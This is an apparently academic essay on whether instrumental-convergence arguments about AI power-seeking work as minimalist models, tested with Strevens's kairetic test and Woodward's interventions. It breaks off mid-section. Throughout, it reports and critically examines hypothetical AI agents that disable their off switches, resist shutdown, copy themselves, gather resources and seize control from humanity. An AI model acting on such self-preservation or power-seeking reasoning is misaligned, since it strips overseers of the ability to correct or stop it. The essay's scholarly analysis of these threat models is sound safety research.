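# Instrumental convergence as a minimalist model: is goal-directed optimization what makes the difference?

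## Instrumental convergence and simplified models

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, such as survival and resources, serve a wide range of final goals, so many agents are likely to pursue them. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else, which is how most people want money. Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence use the thesis to predict how machines that nobody has built yet might behave. Whatever such a machine is for, it will probably have a reason to keep running, gather resources and stop people from interfering. This behaviour is usually called power-seeking.

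Proponents argue for the instrumental convergence thesis by describing an agent with a goal, and they say almost nothing about how that agent was trained, built or deployed. Critics consider this omission a flaw. But scientists often leave things out of their models, and sometimes a model explains something only because of what they left out. Whether this defence works for instrumental convergence depends on what the argument contains and what kind of simplification the omission is.

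### The argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a simple example in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016). A robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee can't do so once somebody has switched it off. It therefore has a strong incentive to disable its off switch and, in the extreme case, to get rid of anyone who might interfere. *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper that models the robot and the human at the switch as two players, explains the incentive the same way. An agent that maximizes expected utility (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability) can't achieve its objective if it is dead, so the incentive arises without any built-in survival instinct.

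*You can't get the coffee if you're dead*, an Alignment Forum entry named after Russell's slogan, restricts the example's conclusion to agents with enough awareness of the big picture to see how being shut down would affect whether they get the coffee. A machine that follows a painted line to the café and back, with no representation of its own off switch, has no basis for reasoning about shutdown.

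Russell was retelling an earlier argument from Steve Omohundro's (2007) *The Basic AI Drives*, published in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference in 2008. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will show certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He claimed that these systems will try to understand and improve themselves, protect themselves from harm and their goals from modification, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

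Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot. It can't play chess once it has been turned off, so letting that happen would serve its goal very badly. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation from March 2008, he added that the robot will try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, and compared the result to a human sociopath obsessed with chess. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal. "I don't care what the goal is," he said. Nor did it matter to him whether engineers had built the system from neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, since he argued that all of them come under the same pressures.

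In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced each drive to a conditional. For example, if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help you play better, then you should try to get more resources. He thought this logic applied to committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria as well as robots. He acknowledged that it fails for "perverse" goals, such as turning yourself off, but set these aside as irrelevant to most real systems.

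The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He wrote that attaining several instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of realizing its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People don't have a drive to file tax returns, for example, even though filing helps with nearly anything they might want to do the next year.

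Bostrom's argument about survival is like Russell's, but it also requires the agent's goal to extend into the future. An agent with such a goal can usually make success more likely by acting later, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. On resources, Bostrom argued that an agent with sufficiently advanced technology could turn matter and energy into something useful for almost any goal, and could gather more of both with less and less effort.

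An agent with a modest goal may still seek more resources. Suppose an agent that maximizes expected utility has the goal of making 32 paperclips, and has made them. It could use extra resources to keep checking that there really are 32. Each check adds less expected utility than the last, but the agent will continue as long as checking sacrifices nothing it values and no other action has higher expected utility.

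Bostrom claimed that these instrumental goals are useful in "a wide range of situations", not in all of them, and he hedged more than people who cite him tend to. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent may not benefit from expanding if doing so takes too many resources, and it may have no opportunity to expand if its rivals have already taken everything. A program that can copy itself need not preserve any particular copy.

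### What goes in and what stays out

The coffee case has only a few elements: a goal, beliefs (chiefly the robot's belief that being shut down would prevent it from getting the coffee), and available means, since the robot must be able to reach its switch. These are connected by the assumption that the robot engages in goal-directed optimization, meaning that it selects actions because of their expected contribution to the goal.

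Russell himself showed that small changes to these assumptions can reverse the conclusion. If the robot's purpose is to realize human values, but it is uncertain what those values are, then a human reaching for the off switch is evidence that the robot is about to do something wrong. The robot therefore has an incentive to leave the switch alone.

The omitted details are another matter. Nothing in the coffee case settles any of the following:

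- The training process: which data and feedback shaped the robot, and whether that process left it with one goal, with many, or with a bundle of habits that only look like a goal from outside.
- The architecture: whether the robot is a neural network or a hand-written planner, whether it remembers yesterday, whether it looks more than a few steps ahead.
- The deployment setting: what tools and permissions the robot has, who is watching, how long each task lasts, and whether other agents work beside it or against it.

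The two groups are not perfectly separate. The argument depends on one fact about deployment, whether the robot can reach its switch, but leaves out the rest, including what made the switch reachable.

Bostrom made the omission deliberately. He described several ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will want. One is to ask who designed it and what goal they meant it to have. Another, if the agent is a digital copy of a human mind, is to ask what that human wanted. Both use the agent's history. When that history is missing, he relied on convergent instrumental reasons, which he thought might allow some predictions even if we know "virtually nothing" about the agent's final goals. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow similarly begins with an imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, about whose intrinsic desires we know nothing.

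Omohundro went further, claiming in his talk that almost every sufficiently powerful system, whatever its history, will converge on one architecture through learning and self-improvement. He argued that inconsistent preferences leave an agent open to exploitation. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ending up better off by its own standards, and other agents can take its money along the way. A system that can examine and rewrite itself has a reason to remove such flaws, including ones that no competitor has found yet, so in the limit it behaves as a rational economic agent.

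If that is right, training and architecture matter only at the start. But this is a substantive claim about self-modifying systems, and the coffee example doesn't establish it. Bostrom doubted a similar claim. He granted that a clever bookie can exploit an agent whose beliefs violate the rules of probability, but an agent that doesn't expect to meet such bookies, or doesn't bet, loses little by staying incoherent. It may even gain, because coherence takes effort.

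### Omission and distortion

Physics students meet simplified models early, usually as a block on a slope. The model assumes there is no friction, so on a slope at angle θ the block accelerates at g sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 degrees, that is about 4.9 metres per second squared.

The student who writes this down has simplified in at least two ways. The formula leaves out the colour of the block, which introduces no falsehood. Philosophers of science call this abstraction. The student also assumes zero friction, knowing that every real slope has some. This is idealization, which Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, defined as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* similarly distinguishes between stripping away properties believed to be irrelevant and deliberately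 distorting the ones that remain.

One possible justification for ignoring friction is that the sums are easier without it, and the student can put it back later. With friction, the acceleration is g(sin θ − μ cos θ), where μ measures how rough the contact is. For a slippery surface with μ at 0.05, the acceleration drops from 4.9 to about 4.5 m/s², so the frictionless model was a decent first try. For a rough surface with μ above roughly 0.58, a block at rest on that slope never moves, so the frictionless model is no use even as a first try.

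She might instead want to explain why a heavy block and a light block of the same material slide down equally fast. Mass cancels out of both formulas, so the explanation holds whatever the value of μ, provided it is the same for both blocks. Leaving out friction is therefore only a rough approximation when the explanandum (the fact or regularity that someone wants to explain) is how fast the blocks slide, but it is entirely harmless when the explanandum is why they keep pace with each other.

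Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, distinguish these justifications by name. In Galilean idealization, a modeller simplifies because the full problem is currently too hard, and expects to restore the detail when methods improve. In minimalist idealization, a modeller includes only the difference-makers, the factors without which the explanandum would no longer follow from the causal story, because the other factors would add nothing to the explanation. Their remaining type, the use of several models at once, matters less here. To find the difference-makers, the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed the kairetic test, which removes or loosens parts of a causal model for as long as the model still entails the explanandum.

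Abstractions need defending as well as idealizations, because a model that leaves out a difference-maker distorts its target even if it contains no falsehood. Sánchez-Dorado (2025), in *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking*, reports Leif Hancox-Li's argument that nobody can distinguish abstraction from idealization in general without first deciding whether the omission is harmless. She also cites Collin Rice's example from biology that a model of development that leaves out the environment gives a distorted account of what the genes do. A model of instrumental convergence that leaves out training may likewise give a distorted account of what the goal does.

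### Do the omitted details make a difference?

Power-seeking arguments simplify in both ways. They leave out training and architecture, which seems to be abstraction. Russell's "sole directive" is closer to the frictionless plane, since anyone who builds a real coffee robot will also want it to avoid the furniture. The single-minded agent has a precedent in economics. Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, recalls that John Stuart Mill studied people as if they wanted only wealth, apart from a dislike of work and a taste for present luxuries. Mill defended this on the grounds that those motives dominate in economic life, and he did not claim that his conclusions held where wealth is not the main aim.

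Mäki advises asking what claim a modeller is making with an assumption that everyone knows to be false. An economist who sets a country's trade to zero might mean that the trade is negligible for her purpose, or only that leaving it out makes the equations easier or that she will add it in a later version. One of these claims can be true when the others are false, and only the claim of negligibility supports a minimalist reading.

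Omohundro made more than one kind of claim about his chess robot. In 2016 he explained that he chose chess because it is simple to understand and seems harmless, which is a justification from convenience. He then asserted that the same logic applies to almost any simple goal, which is a claim that the choice of goal is irrelevant. His phrase "of any design" makes a similar, sweeping claim that an AI's design is irrelevant.

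Critics reject this minimalist model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes expected utility maximization as intractable and only weakly informative about actual AI, and recommends analysing the mechanisms of existing systems. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that we cannot infer what a given agent will do from what most possible goals favour without assumptions about its capacity to learn, its training environment and possibly its architecture. On this view, the details the model omits affect the outcome, as friction does on a rough slope.

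Adding detail can make a model's results harder to explain, though. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) discusses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households with mild preferences about their neighbours sort themselves into separate districts. If the model included a realistic psychology, a real city map and real obstacles to moving house, the sorting might well still happen, but nobody could tell which part of the model produced it. A power-seeking argument that included every fact about some 2026 language model would have the same problem.

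Leaving out details such as the training process may be justified for some claims and not others, depending on whether the details make a difference. The claim that an agent with a future-oriented goal has some reason to avoid shutdown is weak, and the training process might be irrelevant to it. The claim that such an agent will seize control from humanity is far stronger, and it could easily depend on things the argument leaves out.

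Treating instrumental convergence as a minimalist model is a reconstruction. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom presented the argument that way, and no published work appears to apply Weisberg's or Strevens's account of explanation to power-seeking arguments. The nearest work uses other tools. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalizes the thesis in decision theory. He finds some truth in it but thinks its predictive use may be limited, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, draws on Aristotle to treat AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from outside them.

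The reconstruction also changes the standard somewhat. Omohundro was warning about what machines will do, whereas a minimalist model can explain a tendency and still predict the behavior of any particular machine poorly. Bostrom allowed for this when he wrote that we can predict that an agent will pursue the convergent instrumental values and use them for its final goals, but that its specific actions may be ones no human would think of.

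## How to tell which factors make a difference

Anyone who defends a model as minimalist has to know which factors make a difference. Weisberg described what a minimalist model contains and why scientists want one, and Strevens worked out a procedure for deciding which factors to include.

### The Ising model

Weisberg illustrated minimalist idealization with the Ising model, which physicists use to study magnets. A real lump of iron has a crystal structure, impurities, and atoms with 26 electrons each. The Ising model has a grid of points, and each point is either up (+1) or down (−1). The energy of the whole grid is

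E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ

where sᵢ is the value at point i, J is a positive number for how strongly neighbours affect each other, and the sum runs over all pairs of neighbours. A pair that agrees lowers the energy by J and a pair that disagrees raises it by J, so the points tend to line up. Heat works against this by flipping points at random.

A flat grid has a sharp dividing temperature of about 2.27 in multiples of J. Below it, most of the points line up and the grid becomes a magnet, while above it the ups and downs cancel out. Iron has a dividing temperature too, at about 770 °C, although nothing in the model is specific to iron. Weisberg thought the model captures the interactions and structures that matter to the phenomenon and leaves out nearly everything else.

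The model can't leave out the number of dimensions, because the transition disappears if the points lie along a line instead of a grid. A flipped stretch of a line has two ends, and each adds 2J of energy, so flipping a million neighbouring points takes no more energy than flipping one. At any temperature above zero, heat will break up the alignment. On a flat grid, the border around a flipped patch gets longer as the patch grows, so larger patches take more energy to flip, and the alignment can last if the grid is cold enough.

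So the number of dimensions makes a difference to the transition, but the chemistry of iron does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, ferromagnets and various liquids and gases behave alike near their critical points, and this shared behaviour depends on features such as dimension and symmetry but not on most of the physical details. Chemistry does matter when the question is why iron's transition happens at 770 °C and nickel's at about 355 °C.

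A Galilean modeller would hope to put the electrons back one day. For a minimalist, that would give a fuller description of iron, but no better explanation of why there is a transition at all. (The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice use "minimal model" in another sense, for a model that explains by showing why most details are irrelevant to some behaviour, and not by accurately representing causes that real systems share.)

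### The kairetic test

Weisberg discussed Strevens's "kairetic" theory of explanation (from the Greek *kairos*, a decisive point) as one version of minimalist idealization. In a summary of his book *Depth*, Strevens (2011) distinguished details that affect how something happens from details that affect whether it happens. On his view, the best explanation is the least detailed causal story that guarantees the outcome, or at least makes it highly probable.

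The test starts from a causal model, which is a set of true statements that together entail the explanandum. Each statement has to describe an event that influenced the outcome, a causal law, or a condition that the law needs in order to operate. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, used the example of a prince who throws a cannonball at a jar. With a window in place of the jar, the model might look like this:

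1. At time t, the prince threw a black 2 kg cannonball towards the window at 10 metres per second.
2. Nothing interfered with the ball's flight.
3. One second later, an ordinary pane of glass was in the ball's path.
4. By the laws of physics, a ball thrown like this will hit a pane in this position hard enough to break it, unless something interferes.

The test starts with a set of statements that together entail that the window broke. Each step deletes or loosens one element and keeps the change only if the statements still entail that the window broke. The test ends when no element can be deleted or loosened any further, and every element that remains is a difference-maker.

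The word "black" can be removed, because the other statements entail that the window breaks whatever colour the ball was. Statement 2 has to stay, because without it the model is compatible with somebody blocking the ball in mid-air.

We can't drop the mass entirely, because a ball of unspecified mass might weigh 2 grams and bounce off the glass. But we can give a range instead of an exact value. In the jar example, Strevens replaced "2 kg" with "between 1 and 10 kg", where the upper limit reflects how much the thrower can lift. So the ball's exact mass made no difference to whether the jar broke, but the fact that it was fairly heavy did.

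How far one quantity can be loosened may depend on how far the others already have been. Suppose the pane breaks whenever the ball arrives with at least 20 joules of kinetic energy, which is ½mv². If the speed is exactly 10 metres per second, the mass can drop to 0.4 kg. If the speed has already been loosened to "at least 5 metres per second", the mass can't drop below 1.6 kg. Loosening mass and speed separately could therefore give different ranges depending on where one starts, so it is safer to loosen them together. The loosest premise requires only that ½mv² be at least 20 joules.

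Deleting a statement from a model is different from denying it. A model with no statement about gravity allows gravity of any strength, not just zero. Gravity could be so strong that the ball hits the floor before it reaches the window. The model therefore no longer entails that the window breaks, so gravity is a difference-maker.

This test is quite demanding for power-seeking arguments. If an argument has no premise about training, its conclusion has to follow for every possible training process, including those that teach a machine to welcome being switched off. Omohundro's claim is this broad, since it covers systems "of any design." A more cautious argument needs a premise that rules out such processes, even if the premise is only that training left the machine with a certain kind of goal.

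The result of the test also depends on how precisely we specify what is being explained. Strevens explains only that the jar broke, not how its pieces flew. Explaining the path of every shard would require restoring the exact mass, along with many other details.

### Influence without difference-making

Almost everything in the universe has some influence on a given event. In another of Strevens's examples, poison kills a sultan while a very bulky courtier is nearby. The courtier's gravity tugs slightly on the molecules involved, which would have moved along slightly different paths if he had been lighter. He influenced the death, but he made no difference to whether the sultan died. Strevens leaves it to physics to describe these influences, and uses the kairetic test to pick out the ones that made a difference.

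A language model's architecture likewise influences every word the model produces, but that alone doesn't show that architecture makes a difference to whether the model resists shutdown. Thorstad's complaint is stronger. He thinks conclusions about a given agent don't follow without details of this kind, and the kairetic test checks whether a conclusion still follows when a factor is left out.

Asking what would have happened without the factor, the obvious alternative to Strevens's test, gives the wrong answer when there is a backup. Suppose the sultan's mother is ready to smash the jar with her own cannonball if the prince fails. The prince's throw breaks the jar, even though the jar would have broken without it.

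Strevens avoids the problem because a factor only has to be essential to one suitable set of true statements. The statements about the prince's throw entail the breakage without one about his grandmother. Adding a statement about her would make the throw redundant in the larger set, but the throw would still be essential to the smaller one.

A machine's behaviour could also have a backup cause. Suppose a machine blocks its own shutdown because it has worked out that being off would ruin its task, but habits copied from stories about robots would otherwise have led it to do the same thing. Removing its goal-directed optimization would then leave the behaviour unchanged, but the optimization would still explain it, provided the habits played no part.

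### The right amount of detail

The kairetic test goes too far if looser premises are always better. Weatherson, in *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem*, imagines that Sam is vomiting after eating a carton of raw eggs. The explanation that Sam ate a carton of raw eggs bought at midday is too specific, and the test correctly removes the time of purchase. But "Sam either ate a carton of raw eggs or drank a bottle of vodka" is plainly a worse explanation than the eggs alone, even though it is looser and also entails the vomiting.

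Strevens blocks such disjunctions by requiring cohesion. All the causal processes that would fit the model have to form a connected set by the standards of fundamental physics. Throwing a brick at 5 miles per hour is very different from throwing it at 30, but a series of slightly faster throws connects them, while no such series connects the eggs to the vodka.

The requirement has to apply to the whole process, not just to how it begins. Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, compares two launches with nearly the same starting conditions. In one, the projectile hits the window. In the other, it misses but breaks the sound barrier, and the sonic boom shatters the glass. These are different ways of breaking a window, so grouping them together does not make an explanation deeper.

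Cohesion is also the weakest part of Strevens's theory. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Strevens wants explanations to balance generality, cohesion and accuracy but never provides a way to measure any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also questions whether physics gives a principled way to decide which processes are close together.

Weatherson objects that cohesion excludes good explanations in the social sciences. His example comes from the economists Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter, who studied auctions of drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Firms that already drilled next to the tract on sale made large profits on average, while firms without a neighbouring tract roughly broke even.

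The explanation uses a game in which two bidders compete for something worth x, a value between 0 and 1. The informed bidder knows x, and the uninformed bidder considers every value equally likely. In equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the informed bidder offers x/2 and the uninformed bidder picks a random offer between 0 and ½.

The profits match this. An uninformed bid of b wins only when x is less than 2b. The prize is then worth b on average, which is what the bidder pays, so the expected profit is zero. The informed bidder wins with probability x and gains x/2 when it wins, for an expected profit of x²/2. Uninformed firms keep bidding because, if they stopped, their rivals could win with a bid of a penny, and bidding would be profitable again.

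Real firms might reach this equilibrium in several ways. Their managers might be perfectly rational, they might worry that their plans will leak, or they might have hired game theorists. Or firms with other strategies might have gone out of business. No smooth series of physical processes connects these routes, so the explanation isn't cohesive by Strevens's standard. Weatherson thinks it is a good explanation anyway, and most economists would presumably agree.

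Instrumental convergence has the same problem, probably in a worse form. Omohundro meant his argument to cover systems as different as theorem provers and insect hives. If cohesion means closeness in fundamental physics, "a system that selects actions because of their expected contribution to a goal" is no more cohesive than "eggs or vodka".

### Background conditions

Strevens's most promising reply uses his idea of an explanatory framework, a set of background facts that an explanation takes as given. Potochnik, in *Explanation and Understanding*, illustrates it with a man who survives being poisoned because of an antidote. If someone asks why he survived, given that he was poisoned, the poison belongs to the background and the antidote makes the difference. Oxygen is also usually part of the background in explanations of fires.

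A framework can also leave out the details of a messy mechanism. Ecologists use the Lotka–Volterra equations to model how predator and prey populations rise and fall. The equations apply to lions hunting zebras and to spiders catching flies, though the two kinds of predation have little in common physically. But if the framework includes the fact that one species preys on the other, the cohesion requirement no longer applies to how the predation happens. Strevens could similarly put the fact that firms reach equilibrium into the framework. The economists would then be explaining why the uninformed firms keep bidding, given that the firms are in equilibrium.

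Weatherson rejects this as defeatist, because economists also want to explain why firms reach equilibrium. He considers two other replies that Strevens might make, but neither works for firms. The first is that some equilibrium explanations are cohesive, meaning that the possible paths to equilibrium are fairly similar, as they are for a ball that settles at the bottom of a basin after being released anywhere on the rim. Firms' routes to equilibrium are not similar in this way. The second is that an explanation can refer to a mechanism without describing it, as when someone explains a room's steady temperature by pointing to its thermostat. This works for one room with one thermostat, but not for an average over many firms that reached equilibrium in different ways. It would fail for a claim about most capable agents for the same reason.

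Weatherson concludes that an explanation in economics should be cohesive by the standards of economics, but he leaves others to define those standards. Hall has a similar idea, that processes count as alike when grouping them helps us organize our causal knowledge effectively.

Strevens ranks explanations that need a framework below "standalone" ones that don't. Potochnik would keep the frameworks but drop this ranking. She points out that biologists constantly use properties such as fitness and camouflage, which take physically very different forms, and rarely try to eliminate them. She also thinks frameworks deal better with small causes. Strevens allows an explanation of Mars's orbit to omit the pull of the other planets for the sake of generality, and holds that the omitted pull then contributes nothing to our understanding of the orbit. Potochnik replies that this depends on the question,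 because someone who asks why Mars has its exact orbit, given the pull of the sun, is asking about the other planets.

Her position seems the better one for AI, since nobody would reject an explanation of a chess program's move because it leaves out the physics of the chips. Its drawback is that nobody tests what is in the framework. If we assume that a machine is a competent optimizer with a goal that extends into the future, training may be irrelevant to why it avoids shutdown, but training could still determine whether any machine fits that description.

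### False statements as flags

So far the test has only removed or loosened true statements, but idealized models also contain false ones. Boyle's law states that, for a fixed quantity of gas at constant temperature, pressure times volume stays roughly the same. The standard explanation assumes that gas molecules are infinitely small and collide only with the walls of the container, but real molecules also collide constantly with one another.

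Strevens argues that the false assumption that gas molecules don't collide does no harm, because collisions make no difference to whether a gas obeys Boyle's law. He thinks the assumption can even be helpful. If the modeller left collisions unmentioned, readers would wonder whether they matter. By denying that molecules collide, when everyone knows they do, the modeller signals that collisions don't matter here.

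Weatherson adds that people shouldn't take such statements too literally. Economists explain why neighbouring petrol stations charge the same price by assuming that drivers can compare prices for free. On Strevens's reading, "free" means that the cost is in a small range that includes zero. How small depends on what the economist wants to explain. The range has to be narrower to explain why petrol stations put up such large price signs.

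The same false assumption can be harmless when explaining one thing and a serious error when explaining another. Weatherson (2004) points out in *Idealisations in Economics* that collisions make a big difference to how fast a gas spreads from an open container. He uses this against Milton Friedman, who thought that the success of economic models in some areas supported using their assumptions in others. Weatherson replies that if an assumption is an idealization, its success in one area shows only that the distortion was irrelevant there.

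A false statement can flag a factor as irrelevant, but it isn't evidence that the factor is irrelevant, because the modeller may be mistaken. Russell's "sole directive" may harmlessly flag a robot's other aims as irrelevant to why it has some reason to protect its off switch. But those aims could affect whether the robot would act on that reason, because they might outweigh it.

*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* discusses philosophers who say the usual way to tell whether a factor makes a difference is to replace a model's false assumption about it with a correct one and see whether the predictions change much. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, disputes that models divide into accurate and inaccurate parts in the first place.

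### Proofs and causes

The kairetic test relies on entailment, which doesn't always follow the direction of causation. Strevens illustrates this with a sultan who insists that horns sound at exactly the same time on both sides of the Bosphorus. Soldiers on each side assemble when they hear their own horn, and the sound doesn't carry over the water. Because the timing is so reliable, the sounding of the European horn entails that the soldiers on the Asian side assembled. The proof fails without the European horn, even though that horn didn't cause those soldiers to assemble.

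A proof can also leave out the real cause. Suppose the sultan's mother resolves to smash a jar if it is still intact in ten minutes, and she never fails. The prince breaks it before then. Her resolution guarantees that the jar will be broken, so a proof that it broke needs no premise about the prince.

Dropping a premise from a proof therefore shows that a factor is causally irrelevant only if each step of the proof corresponds to a link in the actual chain of causes, so Strevens accepts only derivations of this kind. The derivation from the mother's resolution fails this condition because, as things turned out, her resolution had no effect.

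Hall doubts that Strevens's definitions are strong enough to enforce the condition. In his example, neuron C fires and makes neuron E fire. Neuron A also fires, and would have triggered E by another route if C hadn't blocked that route. Intuitively, E fired because of C. But A's firing, together with the wiring and the laws, also entails that E fired, and Hall finds no satisfactory reason in the official definitions to reject that derivation. If he is right, people applying the test sometimes have to rely on what they already know about the causal process.

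Suppose one mathematician proves a theorem about power-seeking for agents that always choose the best available action, and another proves the same conclusion without that assumption. The second proof shows that the conclusion doesn't require perfect choice. But optimization could still play a part in how a particular machine comes to resist shutdown. The proof could rule that out only if its steps corresponded to what happens in the machine.

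### Changing the factor

The philosopher James Woodward's test starts from interventions rather than a proof. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or how likely E is. An intervention is an experimental change to C that affects E only through C, if at all. Randomized experiments are the standard example.

The two tests give the same results for the cannonball. The window would still break if the ball were painted red, but not if it were swapped for a 2-gram ball, so mass makes a difference and colour doesn't. Woodward's test also easily rules out birth control pills as the reason a man who takes them doesn't become pregnant, because he wouldn't become pregnant without them either.

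Woodward thinks an explanation should tell us what would have happened if things had been different. A good explanation of why the window broke would let us predict what a lighter ball or a slower throw would have done. Such predictions hold only over a certain range. Under Hooke's law, for instance, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, but this stops being true if it is stretched too far.

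The intervention test is practical for studying AI because researchers can change one factor and observe the result. They don't need a complete causal model, which nobody has for a large neural network, or a physics-based judgement of whether two systems are similar enough. But they may struggle to change one factor without changing others. Training a model on different text to alter its goals will probably alter its skills too, making it unclear which change caused any new behaviour.

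Backup causes also complicate experiments. If the sultan's mother is still standing by, stopping the prince from throwing won't save the jar, so an experimenter has to stop her too. Experiments on today's models also cover only the range of systems and conditions that the researchers tried. Omohundro and Bostrom were writing about machines far outside that range, so their predictions need an argument as well as experiments.

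Some critics think Woodward's test favours too much detail, because a description at the lowest level will always answer more questions about what would have happened if conditions had been different. Strevens's test handles excess detail better, since it removes anything not needed to explain the phenomenon. Woodward's test is better for checking whether a removed factor was irrelevant.

### A checklist

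Anyone who wants to know whether a factor makes a difference to power-seeking can work through these steps:

1. State the explanandum precisely, including whether it concerns a reason, a tendency or an action.
2. List the background conditions, and don't treat them as irrelevant just because the argument holds them fixed.
3. Delete or loosen the factor, allowing it to take any value that is left open, and see whether the conclusion still follows.
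4. Make sure the cases that remain have more in common than the outcome.
5. Compare each step of the argument with what happens in the system itself.
6. Where the argument contains a false assumption, replace it with a realistic one and see what changes.
7. If possible, change the factor in a real system while holding the others fixed, and record the range of conditions that the experiment covered.

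## Which claim about power-seeking is being explained

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence moves from the claim that certain means would help with many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue those means. Thorstad calls these claims Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and he thinks the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe depends on a claim stronger than either. This claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many agents are likely to pursue such means so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

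Anyone who studies existing AI systems may also want to explain why one particular system sought power, or why it did so when another system didn't. Whether training, for example, makes a difference may depend on which of these five explananda we mean.

### Power would help with many goals

Goal Realization is a claim about goals and means, so it could be true even if no agent ever acted on it. It requires only that the agent has a goal and can use power to make progress towards it.

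The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that we can't assess this claim, obvious as it may seem, until we know what it means for an action to promote a goal. The natural answer is that the action makes success more likely. For example, opening an umbrella in the rain promotes staying dry, unless the umbrella is full of holes.

If promoting a goal means making success more likely, we need to say what the action is compared with. We could compare it with doing nothing. Sharadin imagines Artie, who has applied for a job that he will get if and only if he does nothing further. Doing nothing guarantees success, but it can't be more likely to succeed than itself, so on this comparison it doesn't promote his goal. We could instead compare the action with not performing it. Suppose an email to either the chair of the department or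 the dean would secure the job, and Artie will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the chair. Writing to the chair guarantees him the job, but he would have got it anyway, so on this comparison it doesn't promote his goal. The sultan's mother raises the same problem, because she stood ready with her own cannonball.

Sharadin's solution is always to name the alternative. Doing φ rather than ψ promotes a goal G if and only if

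P(G | φ) > P(G | ψ)

This changes Bostrom's argument, because the claim that acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal is now incomplete until we specify the alternative. The claim is plausible if the alternative is acquiring nothing, but then it implies danger only when an agent has to choose between extreme resources and none. Sharadin compares it to the claim that Brett, almost whatever he wants, has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. Brett is a threat only if he is likely to face that choice. Sharadin suggests we could keep AI agents from facing an all-or-nothing choice by guaranteeing them a moderate income.

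If the alternative to seeking power is acquiring moderate resources, the claim would imply danger, but Sharadin thinks it is false for a wide range of goals. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

Some philosophers use a different account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit the goal better. If Sia wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach, each grain she counts improves the fit. Acquiring a fortune doesn't, because it leaves the number of grains she has counted unchanged. On this account, extreme resources promote a goal only if having them is part of the goal. This is probably a smaller problem for Bostrom, who was plainly thinking about the chances of success. Supporters of the fit account usually add a probabilistic clause to it anyway, so they too need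 to name an alternative.

The gum example is also less secure than it looks, because extra resources rarely leave the probability of success exactly unchanged. Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips could always use more resources to check its count again, and a gum buyer with a million dollars could guard against the shop being shut. But this gives an agent only a small reason to seek more resources, which is easy to outweigh, and Sharadin suspects that most dangerous instrumental reasons are very weak.

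Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, for which more resources would remain useful. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown most goals to be like this. He also distinguishes having extreme resources from trying to get them. He would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them, because the pursuit is difficult and can fail in worse ways than a modest attempt would. This is a good point about people, but it is weaker for an agent that could acquire almost anything with little effort, because trying to get resources would then be nearly the same as having them. So how much this reply should reassure us depends on the agent's abilities and surroundings as well as its goal.

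### Many agents will pursue power

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits to compromising these values now and then, but he won't abandon them, however much he stands to gain.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) makes the same point in a general form. Staying switched on may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals taken together, so we need to know what the other goals are and how much weight each goal has. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 and leaving its off switch alone at 5. Disabling the switch would raise its chance of finishing from 60% to 90%, which is worth 3, so it leaves the switch alone. If it valued the task at 20, the same improvement would be worth 6 and it would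 disable the switch. Both agents optimize, and survival is useful for the task in both cases, but they give the task different weights.

The agent also has to be able to act on its reasons. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, lists the requirements in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* The agent must be able to make plans, and its planning must drive its behaviour, since a language model might be able to plan while something else produces its output. It must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and the plans it considers must include one for seizing power.

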